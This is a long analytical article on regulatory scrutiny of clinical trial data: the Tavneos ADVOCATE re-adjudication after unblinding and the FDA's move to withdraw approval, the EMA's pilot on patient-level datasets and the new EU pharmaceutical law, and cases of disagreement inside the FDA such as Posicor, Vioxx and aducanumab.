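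| November 13 | Bekker and Yue list nine patients. The statistician calculates that the result will be significant if five of them become successes |
| November 14 | Medpace sends the nine files to the committee's chairman, David Jayne, who does not know the treatments |
| November 20 | Second database lock, after Jayne changes his decisions: p = 0.0132 |

"We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here," Bekker wrote in his email of November 9.

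Six of the nine patients were on Tavneos, and Jayne moved five of them to sustained remission. The changes helped the three prednisone patients' results only at week 26. None could have counted as a success at week 52, because two had left the trial early and the third had apparently taken too many steroids. The FDA argues that this was obvious when the company chose them, so including them did nothing to balance the list.

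The trial's article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported sustained remission in 109 of 166 Tavneos patients and 90 of 164 prednisone patients. Without the five changes, the Tavneos figure would have been 104. The changes widened the gap between the groups from 7.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A plain two-proportion test gives a p-value of 0.15 before the changes and 0.045 after them. The company's planned test gave lower values both times, but under both tests the changes moved the p-value from above 0.05 to below it.

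### Why the FDA's review missed it

ChemoCentryx applied for approval in July 2020. The FDA's reviewers sent several requests for information about the committee's decisions. They also recalculated the primary endpoints from those decisions and confirmed the company's results, as Amgen (2026) points out in its reply to the agency. Even the most careful recalculation would have confirmed them, because the files already contained the five new decisions. The decisions, disease scores, steroid records and results table all agreed with each other. The files did not include the first set of decisions or the analysis based on them.

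In December 2020 the reviewers came close to discovering the change when they asked when the company had finished its documents and unblinded the trial. The statistical analysis plan differed from the original protocol, and they worried that someone had seen the results before choosing the analysis. ChemoCentryx replied that it had finished the plan before "the freeze of the study database, which occurred on 20 November 2019". The plan was dated October 28, before either lock, so the answer to the reviewers' main worry was correct. But the company had changed the data rather than the plan, and its reply gave the date of the second lock without mentioning the first.

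The company's trial report gave the same single date. It did disclose that, after the lock, staff had found some small errors in a different measure, a score of lasting damage. It printed both the original and corrected tables. A reviewer reading this could reasonably have assumed the company was reporting all its late changes.

Several records outside the application would have shown what had happened:

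| Record | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Lock approval form and request to break the randomization code, November 5 | An earlier lock and unblinding |
| First results tables, November 7 | p = 0.1025 |
| Emails and the list of nine patients, November 9–14 | Who chose the patients, when, and what they already knew |
| Form approving changes after the lock, November 15 | Permission to alter a locked database |
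| The committee's original and revised forms | Which decisions changed |
| Audit trail of the electronic data system | The date of each change |

Amgen says that documents on the changes were available for review in the trial master file, the sponsor's archive of a trial's records. That is a weak defense, because a reviewer has no reason to ask for records of a database lock she doesn't know about. The charts at the trial sites would have matched the submitted data, but an inspector visiting ChemoCentryx or Medpace who compared the lock forms with the trial report would probably have noticed the mismatch quickly. It would take even less work to have every sponsor sign a list of every time anyone locked, unlocked or unblinded the database, and to ask the contractor separately for the same list.

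Even without knowing about the first analysis, the FDA's primary review team recommended against approving Tavneos, and the agency's outside advisers voted 10–8 in favor. The director of the reviewing division disagreed with his team. He thought the win on sustained remission, the trial's safeguards against bias and the need for more treatments for a rare disease justified some flexibility. The head of the office above him agreed, and the FDA approved the drug on October 7, 2021. According to the FDA, the division director would not have recommended approval had he known about the first analysis.

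### How the first analysis came to light

Shareholders sued ChemoCentryx in May 2021, claiming that it had misled them about the drug. The lawsuit gave their lawyers access to internal documents and let them question Bekker and Yue under oath. Their paid expert, Marc Walton, described the first analysis and the nine patients in a report that the lawyers filed with the court on May 29, 2025. The FDA learned of it soon afterward and in July asked Amgen for a full account. Amgen confirmed the main facts in August. The court dismissed the lawsuit the same month, and the FDA says the court's opinion did not address the allegations about the data.

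More than three years after approving the drug, the FDA learned what had happened through a lawsuit that the shareholders lost. Amgen objects that Walton worked from an incomplete set of documents the lawyers picked for him, which included only the first of Bekker's two days of testimony. That objection would matter more if Amgen disputed the sequence of events, but the disagreement is about whether the company was entitled to act as it did.

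In January 2026 the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos voluntarily, and Amgen refused. The April letter began the formal withdrawal process under section 505(e) of the drug law, which requires the agency to offer the company a hearing first. The FDA relies on two of the grounds in that section. The first is that new information, weighed together with the old, leaves no substantial evidence that the drug works, and the second is that the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact. The second ground can apply even to a drug that works, so better evidence that Tavneos works would not rebut it.

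### Did the charter allow a second look?

In its reply, dated July 23, 2026, Amgen first argues that the company followed rules it had written in advance. The committee's charter allowed the chairman to receive lists of changed data, with the sponsor's questions and comments, and to decide whether a patient needed a new decision.

The FDA reads the same section differently. In its reading, a completed form was not to go back to the committee, and new decisions were for cases in which a trial site had later changed a patient's data. No site had changed any data for the nine patients. Amgen stresses that nobody altered the clinical records. This is a good answer to any suggestion that the company invented data, but it weakens the argument from the charter, because altered records were the reason for reopening a case.

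The charter also stated that "no changes may be entered into EDC after data base lock". EDC was the electronic system that held the committee's decisions, and ChemoCentryx entered the new ones there between the two locks. Another clause ruled out sending disease scores for review after unblinding. The FDA treats that clause as a ban on any new remission decision, though it admits that the wording looks narrower. The FDA doesn't need this second argument, because the first clause is clear. Amgen can point out that Yue and Medpace staff signed a form approving the late changes, but a lock gives little protection if the sponsor can reopen the database after seeing a disappointing result.

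### Were the first decisions wrong?

Amgen has a better case when it says that some of the original decisions were mistakes. It sorts the nine patients into three kinds of error, with one patient counted twice: for six, the committee wrongly counted steroids taken for another illness against them; for three, it overlooked an unscheduled visit that supplied the missing result; and for one, there was a typing error.

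On October 24, 2019, before anyone saw the results, Medpace told Bekker that four of the nine had taken steroids for something other than vasculitis, and he agreed that they could count as in remission. Nobody passed the four cases to the committee. Two of them later became successes at week 52. A rough interpolation between the two p-values suggests that correcting only those two would have brought the p-value to about 0.05. If the company had acted on the four cases in October, it might have reached statistical significance fairly, or narrowly missed it.

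The typing error accounts for a third success, and the FDA accepts that this was a different kind of mistake from the others. The change to the result for Patient 534-001, who was on Tavneos, is harder to defend. At the blinded meeting in October, Bekker had listed this patient as a non-responder because nobody could assess the patient's response at week 26. After unblinding, he and Yue argued that an unscheduled visit had supplied the result. They may have been right, but they changed their minds only after learning that the trial had fallen short.

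The larger problem is how the company looked for mistakes. Suppose a committee makes ten errors, five that turn failures into successes and five that turn successes into failures. A search limited to patients marked as failures can find only the second five, and correcting them will raise the success rate even though the committee's errors favored neither outcome. Yue's search on November 12 covered both treatment groups but included only patients the committee had marked as not in remission. Amgen says that Bekker and Yue reviewed the remission data of all the patients. The FDA replies that they seem to have concentrated on patients marked as failures who had perfect scores, and that they would probably not have searched at all if the first result had been positive.

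Jayne did not know which treatment each patient had received, which protected his own judgment but did not affect which files reached him. The company chose those files after it had seen the original results, and it correctly predicted the week 52 outcome in both groups before he opened any of them. Amgen compares him to a judge applying an existing law to an unchanged record, but that comparison leaves out how the files were chosen.

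### What Duke found

In early 2026 Amgen hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute, which had also re-examined RECORD, to judge every ADVOCATE patient again. Duke's doctors did not know which treatment each patient had received or how the patient had been judged before. I calculated the table's November 5 figures and Duke's patient counts from the published numbers, and doubled Duke's one-sided p-value of 0.0282 to make it two-sided like the others.

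| Sustained remission at week 52 | Tavneos | Prednisone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lock, November 5, 2019 | 104 of 166 (62.7%) | 90 of 164 (54.9%) | 0.1025 |
| Second lock, November 20, 2019 | 109 of 166 (65.7%) | 90 of 164 (54.9%) | 0.0132 |
| Duke, 2026 | 102 of 166 (61.4%) | 86 of 164 (52.4%) | 0.056 |

Duke estimated an advantage of 9.8 percentage points for Tavneos, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 19.9, so the drug narrowly missed the test the FDA had set in 2016. At week 26 the estimated difference was only 2.2 points. Amgen gives the week 26 rates as 67.1% on Tavneos and 68.1% on prednisone, but it has probably swapped them. No whole number of the 166 Tavneos patients comes to 67.1%, while 110 of the 164 prednisone patients does.

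Amgen emphasizes a different result, that Tavneos was *non-inferior* to prednisone at both dates. This means the trial ruled out its being worse by more than 20 points, a margin fixed in advance. Patients on Tavneos also relapsed less often, and their median steroid exposure was more than 80% lower. Similar control of the disease with far fewer steroids is a real benefit for a patient who has suffered side effects from prednisone. But everyone in the trial also took other powerful drugs. If those drugs were mostly responsible for controlling the disease, a capsule with no effect might have done about as well as prednisone too, which is a good reason to ask for clear evidence that Tavneos is better.

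Before Duke finished, the FDA had already rejected any new readjudication. It argued that each extra analysis adds a chance of a false positive, that different doctors may reach different decisions from the same records, and that people who know the earlier results may be biased. The first argument is generally sound. A useless drug has about a 5.1% chance of producing a result at least as favorable as p = 0.1025, compared with 2.5% for the usual threshold. If companies could always turn results that close to the threshold into passes, useless drugs would pass about twice as often.

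The argument is weaker against Duke's readjudication. Duke judged all the patients, not a selected few, and Amgen sent the FDA Duke's charter and analysis plan in March, before the results were known. Robert Gibbons, a biostatistician at the University of Chicago who gave a declaration for Amgen, says that a single independent readjudication does not create the usual problem of repeated testing. Amgen adds that the FDA has relied on readjudicated data in other approvals. The FDA also made Duke's job harder by publishing the nine patients' identification numbers and treatments in April, during the readjudication. Amgen had Duke's doctors attest that they had not seen this information.

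I think the FDA should have been willing to look at Duke's results, but they don't support the claim on which it approved the drug. The November 5 analysis and Duke's both missed the threshold. The only analysis that met it came after the company had seen the results and chosen which patients to send back. None of this shows that Tavneos doesn't work, and Duke's estimate is compatible with a large benefit or with none.

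### Were the statements untrue?

ChemoCentryx wrote in its trial report that the study team did not know patients' treatments until after the database "had been cleaned and locked". This was true of the lock on November 5 but false of the lock on November 20, the only one the company mentioned in its application, because Bekker had received the unblinded results on November 8.

Amgen replies that the FDA has not identified any untrue statement and that no regulation required ChemoCentryx to supply the missing information. Amgen also says it is "unfortunate" that the application did not mention the 2019 readjudication, and that it would have handled the matter differently. The FDA points to its rules, under which applications should include the results of statistical analyses and all other information pertinent to the review.

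Whether an omission can make an application untrue is a fair legal question, but the sentence about blinding is more than an omission, because anyone who reads it alongside the only date given will believe something false. Amgen also complains that the FDA added this ground only after the company refused to withdraw the drug. That may be a reason to question the agency's motives, but it doesn't affect whether the sentence was true.

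The FDA's broader argument is that a company would risk little by hiding a failed analysis if, once caught, it could keep its drug on the market while it tried again.

### The journal, Europe and the FDA hearing

In June 2026 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the trial's article at the request of two of its authors. The two said they had not known that the nine patients' results were changed after the lock and unblinding, according to BioSpace's *Tavneos no longer available for new patients in UK*.

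The European Union revoked Tavneos's authorization in August. *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026) reported that European regulators cited "serious breaches" of the trial's protocol. In September, after concerns about the reliability of the trial data, Britain barred new patients from starting the drug and gave current patients six months to switch. Britain plans to revoke the authorization fully on March 1, 2027. Amgen said the British regulator had not given enough weight to the other evidence for the drug, including studies of patients in ordinary care.

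Those studies are less persuasive than Amgen suggests. In a large study of insurance claims, patients on Tavneos had about 19% fewer relapses, but the confidence interval ran from 41% fewer to 13% more. Doctors chose who received the drug, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Tavneos stays on sale in the United States until Amgen removes it or the FDA commissioner orders its withdrawal, according to FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*. The commissioner can refuse a hearing if Amgen fails to show a genuine dispute about the facts. Amgen has asked for a hearing before an advisory committee and can go to court if it loses, as UA.News' *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US* notes. Amgen was still waiting for an answer in early September, and no ruling seems to have followed. The official who signed the April letter left the FDA in May. The White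 House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November, as Gardner (2026) reported in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, so it is unclear who will decide.

Patients face risks whether Tavneos stays on the market or is withdrawn. By Amgen's count, about 3,500 Americans were taking the drug in February 2026. Without it, they would probably return to steroids, which are also harmful. But by October 2024 the FDA had identified 76 cases of liver injury linked to Tavneos, including 54 hospitalizations and eight deaths. Amgen says the most serious cases were mainly in Japan, and it has strengthened the warnings on the American label. The FDA argues that even a small risk of fatal liver damage isn't justified for a drug with no proven benefit, though it is not seeking withdrawal on safety grounds alone.

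A new randomized trial could settle whether Tavneos works. When the FDA approved the drug, it required such a trial, mainly to study safety, and the company agreed to measure effectiveness too. The trial had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients as of Amgen's last annual report before the April letter.

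## What the European Medicines Agency receives

The European Union authorized Tavneos in early 2022 under a system that doesn't routinely give regulators patient-level data in a form they can analyze. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new drugs for all member countries. It works mainly from *clinical study reports*, the sponsor's long written accounts of each trial, and from summaries of them. The agency still described its assessments this way in July 2025 (EMA, 2025).

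Companies send the EMA individual patients' records, but as PDF files (Rueckbeil, 2024, *Clinical trials raw data pilot*). An assessor can look up a single patient in a PDF, but to rerun a test on 4,000 patients she would first have to convert the pages back into data.

### How the EMA assesses a drug

The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use draws its members from the national drug agencies. It appoints two of them as *rapporteurs*, each of whom leads an assessment team at a national agency. Other countries comment on the teams' reports, and around day 120 the committee sends the company a list of questions. The day count pauses until the company answers, which often takes months. A second list may follow around day 180. The committee gives its opinion by day 210, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the legal decision.

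In the invented eczema trial, a European assessor could notice the six missing patients, because a study report has to account for everyone randomized. She could add them back using only the totals, and she could build the tipping-point table, which needs only counts. She could not work out the liver cases, because the totals don't show which patients appear under more than one diagnosis. If the endpoint were a score measured at many visits, she would need the company to run most new analyses.

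An assessor who asks the company for another analysis gets it from people who know the data well, and the company is accountable for its written answer. But those people also chose the first analysis, and the assessor only gets answers to questions she thought to ask.

According to EMA's *Information about the raw data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2022), existing EU law lets the committee require companies to supplement their applications, including with patient-level data, and companies must respond fully and promptly. The FDA can also demand more records, but it already has the datasets, and what it finds in them often gives it reason to ask.

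Japan's regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), has data requirements closer to the FDA's. It began accepting standard datasets in October 2016 and made them compulsory for new drug applications in April 2020.

| | EMA | FDA | PMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the drug | Teams at two national agencies, then a committee | The agency's own staff | The agency's own staff, with outside experts |
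| Patient-level data sent by default | PDF listings | SDTM and ADaM files | SDTM and ADaM files for the main trials |
| Who runs a new analysis | Usually the company, when asked | Usually the reviewers | The reviewers or the company |
| Target for a standard new drug | 210 days, not counting waits for the company | Ten months after a 60-day check | 12 months, including waits for the company |
| Who makes the decision | European Commission | FDA | Health ministry |

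Japan's experience suggests that a regulator can learn to handle datasets within a few years, though its reviewers all work for one agency, which made the job easier than it would be for a network of national agencies. Datasets also have limits, since Japan's regulator, the FDA and the EMA received different amounts of data on Tavneos and all three approved it. Japan did so in September 2021, shortly before the FDA.

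### The pilot that began in 2022

In 2020 a task force of European regulators recommended testing whether patient-level data would improve assessments. The EMA started its pilot in September 2022 and aimed to include about ten applications. Participation was voluntary for both companies and rapporteurs. Companies sent SDTM and ADaM files and could follow the same standards they used for the FDA or the PMDA.

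The pilot used the data to analyze a drug's benefits and harms, model how the body handles the drug and responds to it, and choose trial sites to inspect. Rapporteurs decided which analyses to run. If a result mattered to the assessment, the EMA shared it with the company and asked the company to reproduce it, which could reveal mistakes in the regulators' own programs.

Recruitment was slow, and by December 2023 the EMA had included five of the 36 applications it had screened. Rueckbeil listed some of the reasons for the exclusions. Some companies never replied, and others had tight deadlines. Sometimes the assessment had already begun, or the company had delayed its application after a rejection by another regulator. Some data packages needed updating because the company had sent another regulator results up to a different date.

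The list in Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, had reached ten by June 2025:

| Type of application | Number | Disease areas |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 6 | Cancer (2), digestive diseases (2), neurology, immunology |
| Biosimilar (a close copy of a biological drug) | 2 | Cancer, hormone disorders |
| Major change to an existing authorization | 2 | Cancer, skin diseases |

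The true number may have been nine, because Rueckbeil had reported a year earlier that the company behind the cancer drug change had postponed its submission and that the parties had agreed to leave it out of the pilot. By December 2025 the EMA had selected 13 applications, according to its *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). That is few for more than three years, given that the agency recommends roughly 100 new medicines a year.

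National agencies did some of the analyses, and a contractor, the Danish drug regulator, did others. One national agency ran its own analysis even though it was only commenting on another team's assessment. The EMA's own staff were supposed to be the third group of analysts, but by the end of 2023 they had not analyzed the benefits and harms in any application. The EMA found that a contractor could be less flexible if the timetable and tasks were fixed in advance. This is a serious drawback for reanalysis, because a reviewer often doesn't know what to check next until she has seen the previous result.

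### What the pilot found

The interim report, EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the period up to December 2023. In that time, the files followed the standards and reviewers could use them, the assessments met their deadlines, and nobody reported a data protection incident.

The evidence for better assessments comes from a survey of participants, for which the EMA received 47 of the 74 responses it had requested. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 83% saw added value in at least one listed area, such as understanding the application better or having fewer questions for the company. 93% thought the data could save time on site inspections or help inspectors choose better sites.

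These are weak measures. The respondents had volunteered for the pilot or worked on it, and it is easy to agree that data helped in "at least one" way. The EMA did not report how many questions or days the data saved, and it had no comparison group of similar applications assessed without data. The interim findings give no example of an opinion that changed because of a reanalysis.

Running analyses themselves made the regulators more aware of statistical pitfalls, including in analyses they concluded they should not routinely request from companies. This finding is more persuasive because it reflects less well on the regulators. An assessor who only reads the company's answer has less chance to discover that the question was flawed.

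After the pilot, the EMA still wanted to test an application for a generic drug and one that relied heavily on modeling, for which it lacked suitable software. Because the pilot was voluntary, it also couldn't show how companies behave when they would rather not hand over their data. Psarelli named applications from uncooperative companies as candidates for deeper analysis, but those companies are the least likely to volunteer.

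Companies told the EMA that the public instructions were clear, but they wanted clearer electronic data requirements and a better technical process for sending the files. Confidentiality was a separate concern because the public can request documents that the agency holds. The EMA wrote a note for companies on how its transparency rules apply to the pilot, and transparency was the first of four topics that Psarelli proposed to work on with industry.

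The EMA has extended the pilot indefinitely. According to its *CHMP workplan 2026* (2026), it surveyed participants again during 2025 and started collecting requirements for a permanent computer system. Psarelli had scheduled a final report for late 2025 and a follow-up for late 2026. But in January 2026 the agency still cited the interim report when it wrote of "early evidence" that such analysis could speed up authorization. The officials who introduced that document called the pilot successful. The pilot showed that regulators can receive and analyze the data, but nobody has shown that it made any drug's assessment faster.

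### What the new EU law requires

In April 2023, the European Commission proposed a reform of EU drug law that would, among other changes, have companies systematically submit patient-level data with new drug applications. Under the preamble that negotiators agreed on in early 2026, companies would still generally have to submit raw data, especially from trials they ran themselves. But the EMA and its committees would not have to examine or use all of it, and could decide which data mattered for each application.

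European assessors would choose what to recalculate, as FDA reviewers already do. The main change is that the European assessors would no longer need to suspect a problem before they could get the files. Leaving the choice to them carries a risk, because if a drug turns out to be harmful, the regulators may have to explain why nobody opened a file they had held for years.

EU governments adopted the pharmaceutical reform on September 28, 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Era For EU Pharma* (2026). The European Parliament's president declared it adopted on November 25, according to CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Reformă istorică în sectorul farmaceutic european* (2026). At the time of the vote, both institutions still had to sign and publish the regulation and the directive. The texts enter into force 20 days after publication, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*.

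Most of the rules apply 24 months after that, though some have different dates, according to CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Pachetul farmaceutic al UE, aproape de adoptarea finală* (2026). If the reform were published in January 2027, the general rules would apply from about February 2029. The National Law Review's *The EU Pharma Package* (2026) had earlier estimated late 2028, assuming that the EU would adopt the reform in the summer.

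The same reform cuts the assessment period from 210 days to 180, according to the EMA statement reprinted in Debrecen Sun's *EMA welcomes political agreement on new EU pharmaceutical legislation* (2025). The EMA attributes the shorter period to a simpler committee structure. Still, assessors would have 30 fewer days for each assessment while they were learning to analyze datasets.

### Is it worth the cost?

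The strongest practical objection is a shortage of skills in the national agencies. The pilot showed that few people there knew the data standards, and that experience with analyzing trial data varied widely. The agencies also needed more statistical programmers, biostatisticians and drug-modeling specialists, and they preferred different software.

In a separate EMA pilot of standard files for animal studies, regulators had received data for 27 applications by the end of 2025 but had analyzed only 15 of them.

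The EMA proposes to run simple standard summaries for every application and save deeper analysis for complex or disputed ones. This is a sensible use of scarce statisticians, but someone has to decide which applications are disputed, and at that stage most of the information comes from the company. The Anturane trial, as reported, looked good enough to earn two favorable editorials. Fully reanalyzing a few randomly chosen uncontroversial applications would give the agency some protection against being misled by a well-written study report.

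Privacy is a weaker objection. Trial files identify patients by code rather than by name, but EU law generally treats them as personal data because the trial site can link the codes to people. Ropes & Gray's *Unpacking the EU Pharma Package* (2026) notes that the new law expressly permits the EMA to use personal health data from clinical trials. European patients' records already go to other regulators. RECORD, the rosiglitazone trial, had no American patients, yet an FDA reviewer read hundreds of its case report forms. Withholding the same files from the EMA would do little to protect those patients' privacy.

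A third objection is that the EMA would repeat the FDA's work. If each agency had a 20% chance of missing a flaw, and their errors were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. Their errors aren't fully independent, because a company that alters the data before sending them misleads both agencies. But a second team would probably catch some of the flaws that the FDA missed because of a reviewer's choices or workload, especially while the FDA is short of reviewers. The extra cost should be modest for companies that have already prepared the files for another regulator, although they won't always be able to send the same package, because data cut-off dates differ.

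Finally, the EMA already has inspections and study reports. Since 2016 it has also published many of the clinical reports companies submit, though with a long interruption, so outsiders can often read more of a company's account in Europe than in the United States. But a published report still contains the analyses the company chose, and inspectors see only a few sites. Nearly all the pilot participants who answered thought patient-level data would help them choose those sites, so the data would make inspections more useful.

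### Do the two agencies reach different decisions?

Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues (2020), a team from the two agencies, compared EMA and FDA decisions on 107 new drug applications from 2014 to 2016. The agencies agreed on more than 90% of them. The most common reason for disagreement was that they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked, and the next most common was that companies had sent them different clinical data.

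The agencies' agreement may not show that datasets matter little, even though the FDA routinely had them and the European agency did not. The agencies share confidential information, so the FDA's findings may influence European decisions. A company may fix a problem that the FDA found before it applies in Europe, or not apply there at all. The same decision can also come with different doses, warnings or groups of patients, and a reanalysis might affect those.

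Downing, Zhang and Ross (2017) compared review times for drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. The median was 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the EMA. Reanalyzing patient-level data evidently doesn't have to make a regulator slow. But the EMA's total includes time spent waiting for companies and for the European Commission, so the gap doesn't show that having the data makes a regulator faster.

Neither study isolates the effect of patient-level data. The agencies also differ in their laws, staff, deadlines and medical practice, and the EMA had almost no applications with datasets to compare with the rest. The pilot now allows that comparison, but with 13 volunteers it can't separate the effect of the data from differences between companies that agree to share them and those that don't.

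Routine submission of patient-level data would let the EMA fairly test whether reanalysis helps assessors find serious problems. It could choose at random which applications get a full reanalysis and record how often assessors find a serious problem in each group. If reanalysis raised that share from 10% to 20%, the agency would need about 200 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about four years of applications for new medicines. It could get an answer sooner by asking assessors to write down their conclusions from the study report, then giving them the data and counting how often they change their minds.

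## Disagreement inside the FDA

Two FDA reviewers can reach opposite conclusions about a drug from the same patient-level data. The agency has rules about who then decides, what goes into the file and how those who are overruled can appeal.

### Who decides

Each reviewer writes and signs an assessment that ends with a recommendation. The head of the relevant clinical office then decides whether to approve a drug with a new active ingredient, while the head of the reviewing division usually decides on a new use of an approved drug. According to the Associated Press article *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*, review scientists and their immediate supervisors have nearly always made these decisions, without the agency's political appointees.

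A director can reject a reviewer's recommendation, but under section 505(l) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, neither managers nor the reviewer may change a scientific review once it is final. For new drugs, the file that the FDA publishes after approval must describe disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. FDA regulations let any employee working on an application add a memo with their own views.

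### How a reviewer can appeal

A reviewer who disagrees with a decision first raises it with their supervisors, level by level, and then appeals in writing within the center. After that, the reviewer can go to an agency-wide board led by the chief scientist, which examines whether the center properly considered the dissenting view and then advises the commissioner.

Ellis Unger, the official who called Marciniak's evidence on RECORD exploratory, used this route in 2016. As an office director, he would normally have made the decision on eteplirsen, the Duchenne drug that the FDA approved because it raised levels of dystrophin. In the biopsies the agency relied on, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%, an increase Unger thought was too small to help anyone. Janet Woodcock, the head of the drug center, overruled him, and he appealed. Robert Califf, then the commissioner,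 deferred to Woodcock's judgment and did not rule on the science himself.

FDA policy forbids retaliation against employees who use its process for resolving scientific disagreements, and federal whistleblower law protects those who report a public danger. These protections have sometimes failed. In 2012 newspapers revealed that the FDA had secretly monitored the computers of several medical device reviewers who had taken their complaints to Congress.

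### How often reviewers disagree

MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, searched the published files of all 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They found at least one disagreement for 42 of the drugs (24%).

| Subject of the disagreement | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Whether to approve the drug | 12 (6.9%) |
| Which patients should get it | 10 (5.7%) |
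| Conditions of approval, such as warnings or follow-up studies | 35 (20.1%) |

Some drugs appear in more than one row. Most disagreements were between disciplines or between reviewers and their managers, and only 12% were among reviewers in the same discipline.

The FDA approved 11 of the 12 disputed drugs on condition that the company run a follow-up study or a program to limit the drug's risks. The FDA also imposes such conditions on many drugs that nobody opposed, so they may not have been a compromise with the dissenters.

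The study covers only approved drugs, so it leaves out every case in which dissenters persuaded the director not to approve a drug. It also misses objections that nobody wrote down. MacGregor and colleagues worried that the integrated review would make disagreements harder to find.

### Posicor

Posicor was a Roche drug for high blood pressure and chest pain. In December 1996 Shaw Chen, the FDA's medical team leader, warned that its trials "cast a shadow of potential risk for serious arrhythmias", according to the Los Angeles Times' *POSICOR*. The data also showed that Posicor interacted dangerously with some other drugs.

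Roche was still running a trial of Posicor in about 2,400 patients with heart failure, and 142 of them had died suddenly. The trial was blinded, so the FDA's reviewers didn't know how many of the 142 had taken the drug, and Roche opposed unblinding it early. The total alone proved little, because people with heart failure often die suddenly. An even split between the two groups would have been reassuring, but if 90 of the 142 had taken the drug, that would have been strong evidence of harm. An independent committee could have checked the split without telling anyone at Roche.

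In February 1997 the FDA's advisers voted 5–3 to recommend approving Posicor. Califf, then a Duke professor and a member of the committee, voted no because patients already had many effective drugs. The FDA approved Posicor that June. Its label warned against combining it with various medicines, starting on line 278.

Within six months the FDA had reports of about 20 patients with dangerously slow heart rates. By the time Roche withdrew Posicor in June 1998, the list of medicines to avoid with it had grown to 26. Chen was clearly right about the interactions. Patients in the heart failure trial had died at a rate about 10% higher on Posicor, but that difference could have been due to chance, so the trial did not settle whether he was right about arrhythmias. Woodcock had co-written an article calling the drug's problems unexpected, but she later conceded that the FDA could perhaps have anticipated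 one of the interactions.

### Antidepressants in children

In 2003 the FDA asked Andrew Mosholder, a child psychiatrist in its drug safety office, to examine whether antidepressants made children suicidal. He combined 22 short placebo-controlled trials covering more than 4,000 patients and found that serious suicide-related events were about 1.9 times as common on antidepressants as on placebo. He recommended discouraging the use of most of these drugs for childhood depression.

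Mosholder's superiors doubted the data because companies had classified events inconsistently; one company, for example, had counted a girl who slapped herself. They asked specialists at Columbia University to reclassify the events without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and they took Mosholder's conclusions off the agenda of an advisory committee meeting in February 2004. His findings leaked to a newspaper, and the FDA opened an investigation to find the source.

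After the Columbia team finished, another FDA reviewer repeated the analysis and got a ratio of 1.95. About 4% of the children on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% on placebo. None of the children in the trials had killed themselves. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning, the strongest warning it can put on a label.

Reclassifying the events was sensible, since blinded experts might have found that the signal came from cases like the girl who slapped herself. Keeping the finding from the committee was much harder to justify. The FDA could have given the advisers Mosholder's estimate along with the reasons to doubt it. The agency advised doctors in March to watch patients closely, but the boxed warning came eight months after the meeting.

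Mosholder was right about the risk, but it is less clear whether the boxed warning helped children overall. Prescriptions fell afterward, and researchers still dispute whether more depressed children went untreated as a result.

### Vioxx

Rofecoxib, sold by Merck as Vioxx, was a painkiller similar to celecoxib. In a large trial published in 2000, patients on a high dose had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA added the trial's result to rofecoxib's label in 2002.

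David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, then studied the records of about 1.4 million members of a California health plan. The risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death was about 3.6 times as high on high-dose Vioxx as on celecoxib, though the confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 10. At ordinary doses the risk was about 1.5 times as high, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

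Before Graham presented the study at a conference in August 2004, his superiors pressed him to soften his conclusion that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. They pointed out that the FDA was not considering such a warning. Graham later told the Senate that a senior manager had called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting in September.

Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days after that meeting because of results from its own trial. Among 2,586 patients who took Vioxx or placebo for up to three years, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. The trial used an ordinary dose, so the danger extended beyond the high doses that Graham had emphasized.

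Graham's superiors had some reason for caution, because doctors had chosen who received which painkiller and he had to adjust for differences between the groups. But they already had a randomized trial that also suggested harm. Graham also estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. That figure is much less certain than the finding of harm, because he calculated it by multiplying risks from particular studies by the number of people who took the drug.

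### Aducanumab

The dispute over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved because it cleared amyloid plaques, was about effectiveness. Biogen, its maker, had run two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients each, and measured decline on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. In the table, a negative number means patients on the drug declined less than those on placebo.

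| Trial | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | −0.26 (p = 0.09) | −0.39 (p = 0.012) |
| ENGAGE | −0.18 (p = 0.23) | +0.03 (p = 0.83) |

Biogen argued that EMERGE's high-dose result was correct and ENGAGE's was misleading. A protocol change had raised the dose for some patients partway through the trials, and fewer patients in ENGAGE had received the full course of the higher dose. Among patients who joined after the change, the two trials' results looked more alike.

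Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, was not persuaded by this explanation, which Biogen had developed after seeing the results. If a larger dose made the difference, the high dose should have done better than the low dose in ENGAGE, but it did worse. He was also concerned that patients and doctors could guess the treatment, because about a third of high-dose patients had brain swelling visible on scans, compared with 3% on placebo. He concluded that Biogen had not provided substantial evidence and needed to run another trial.

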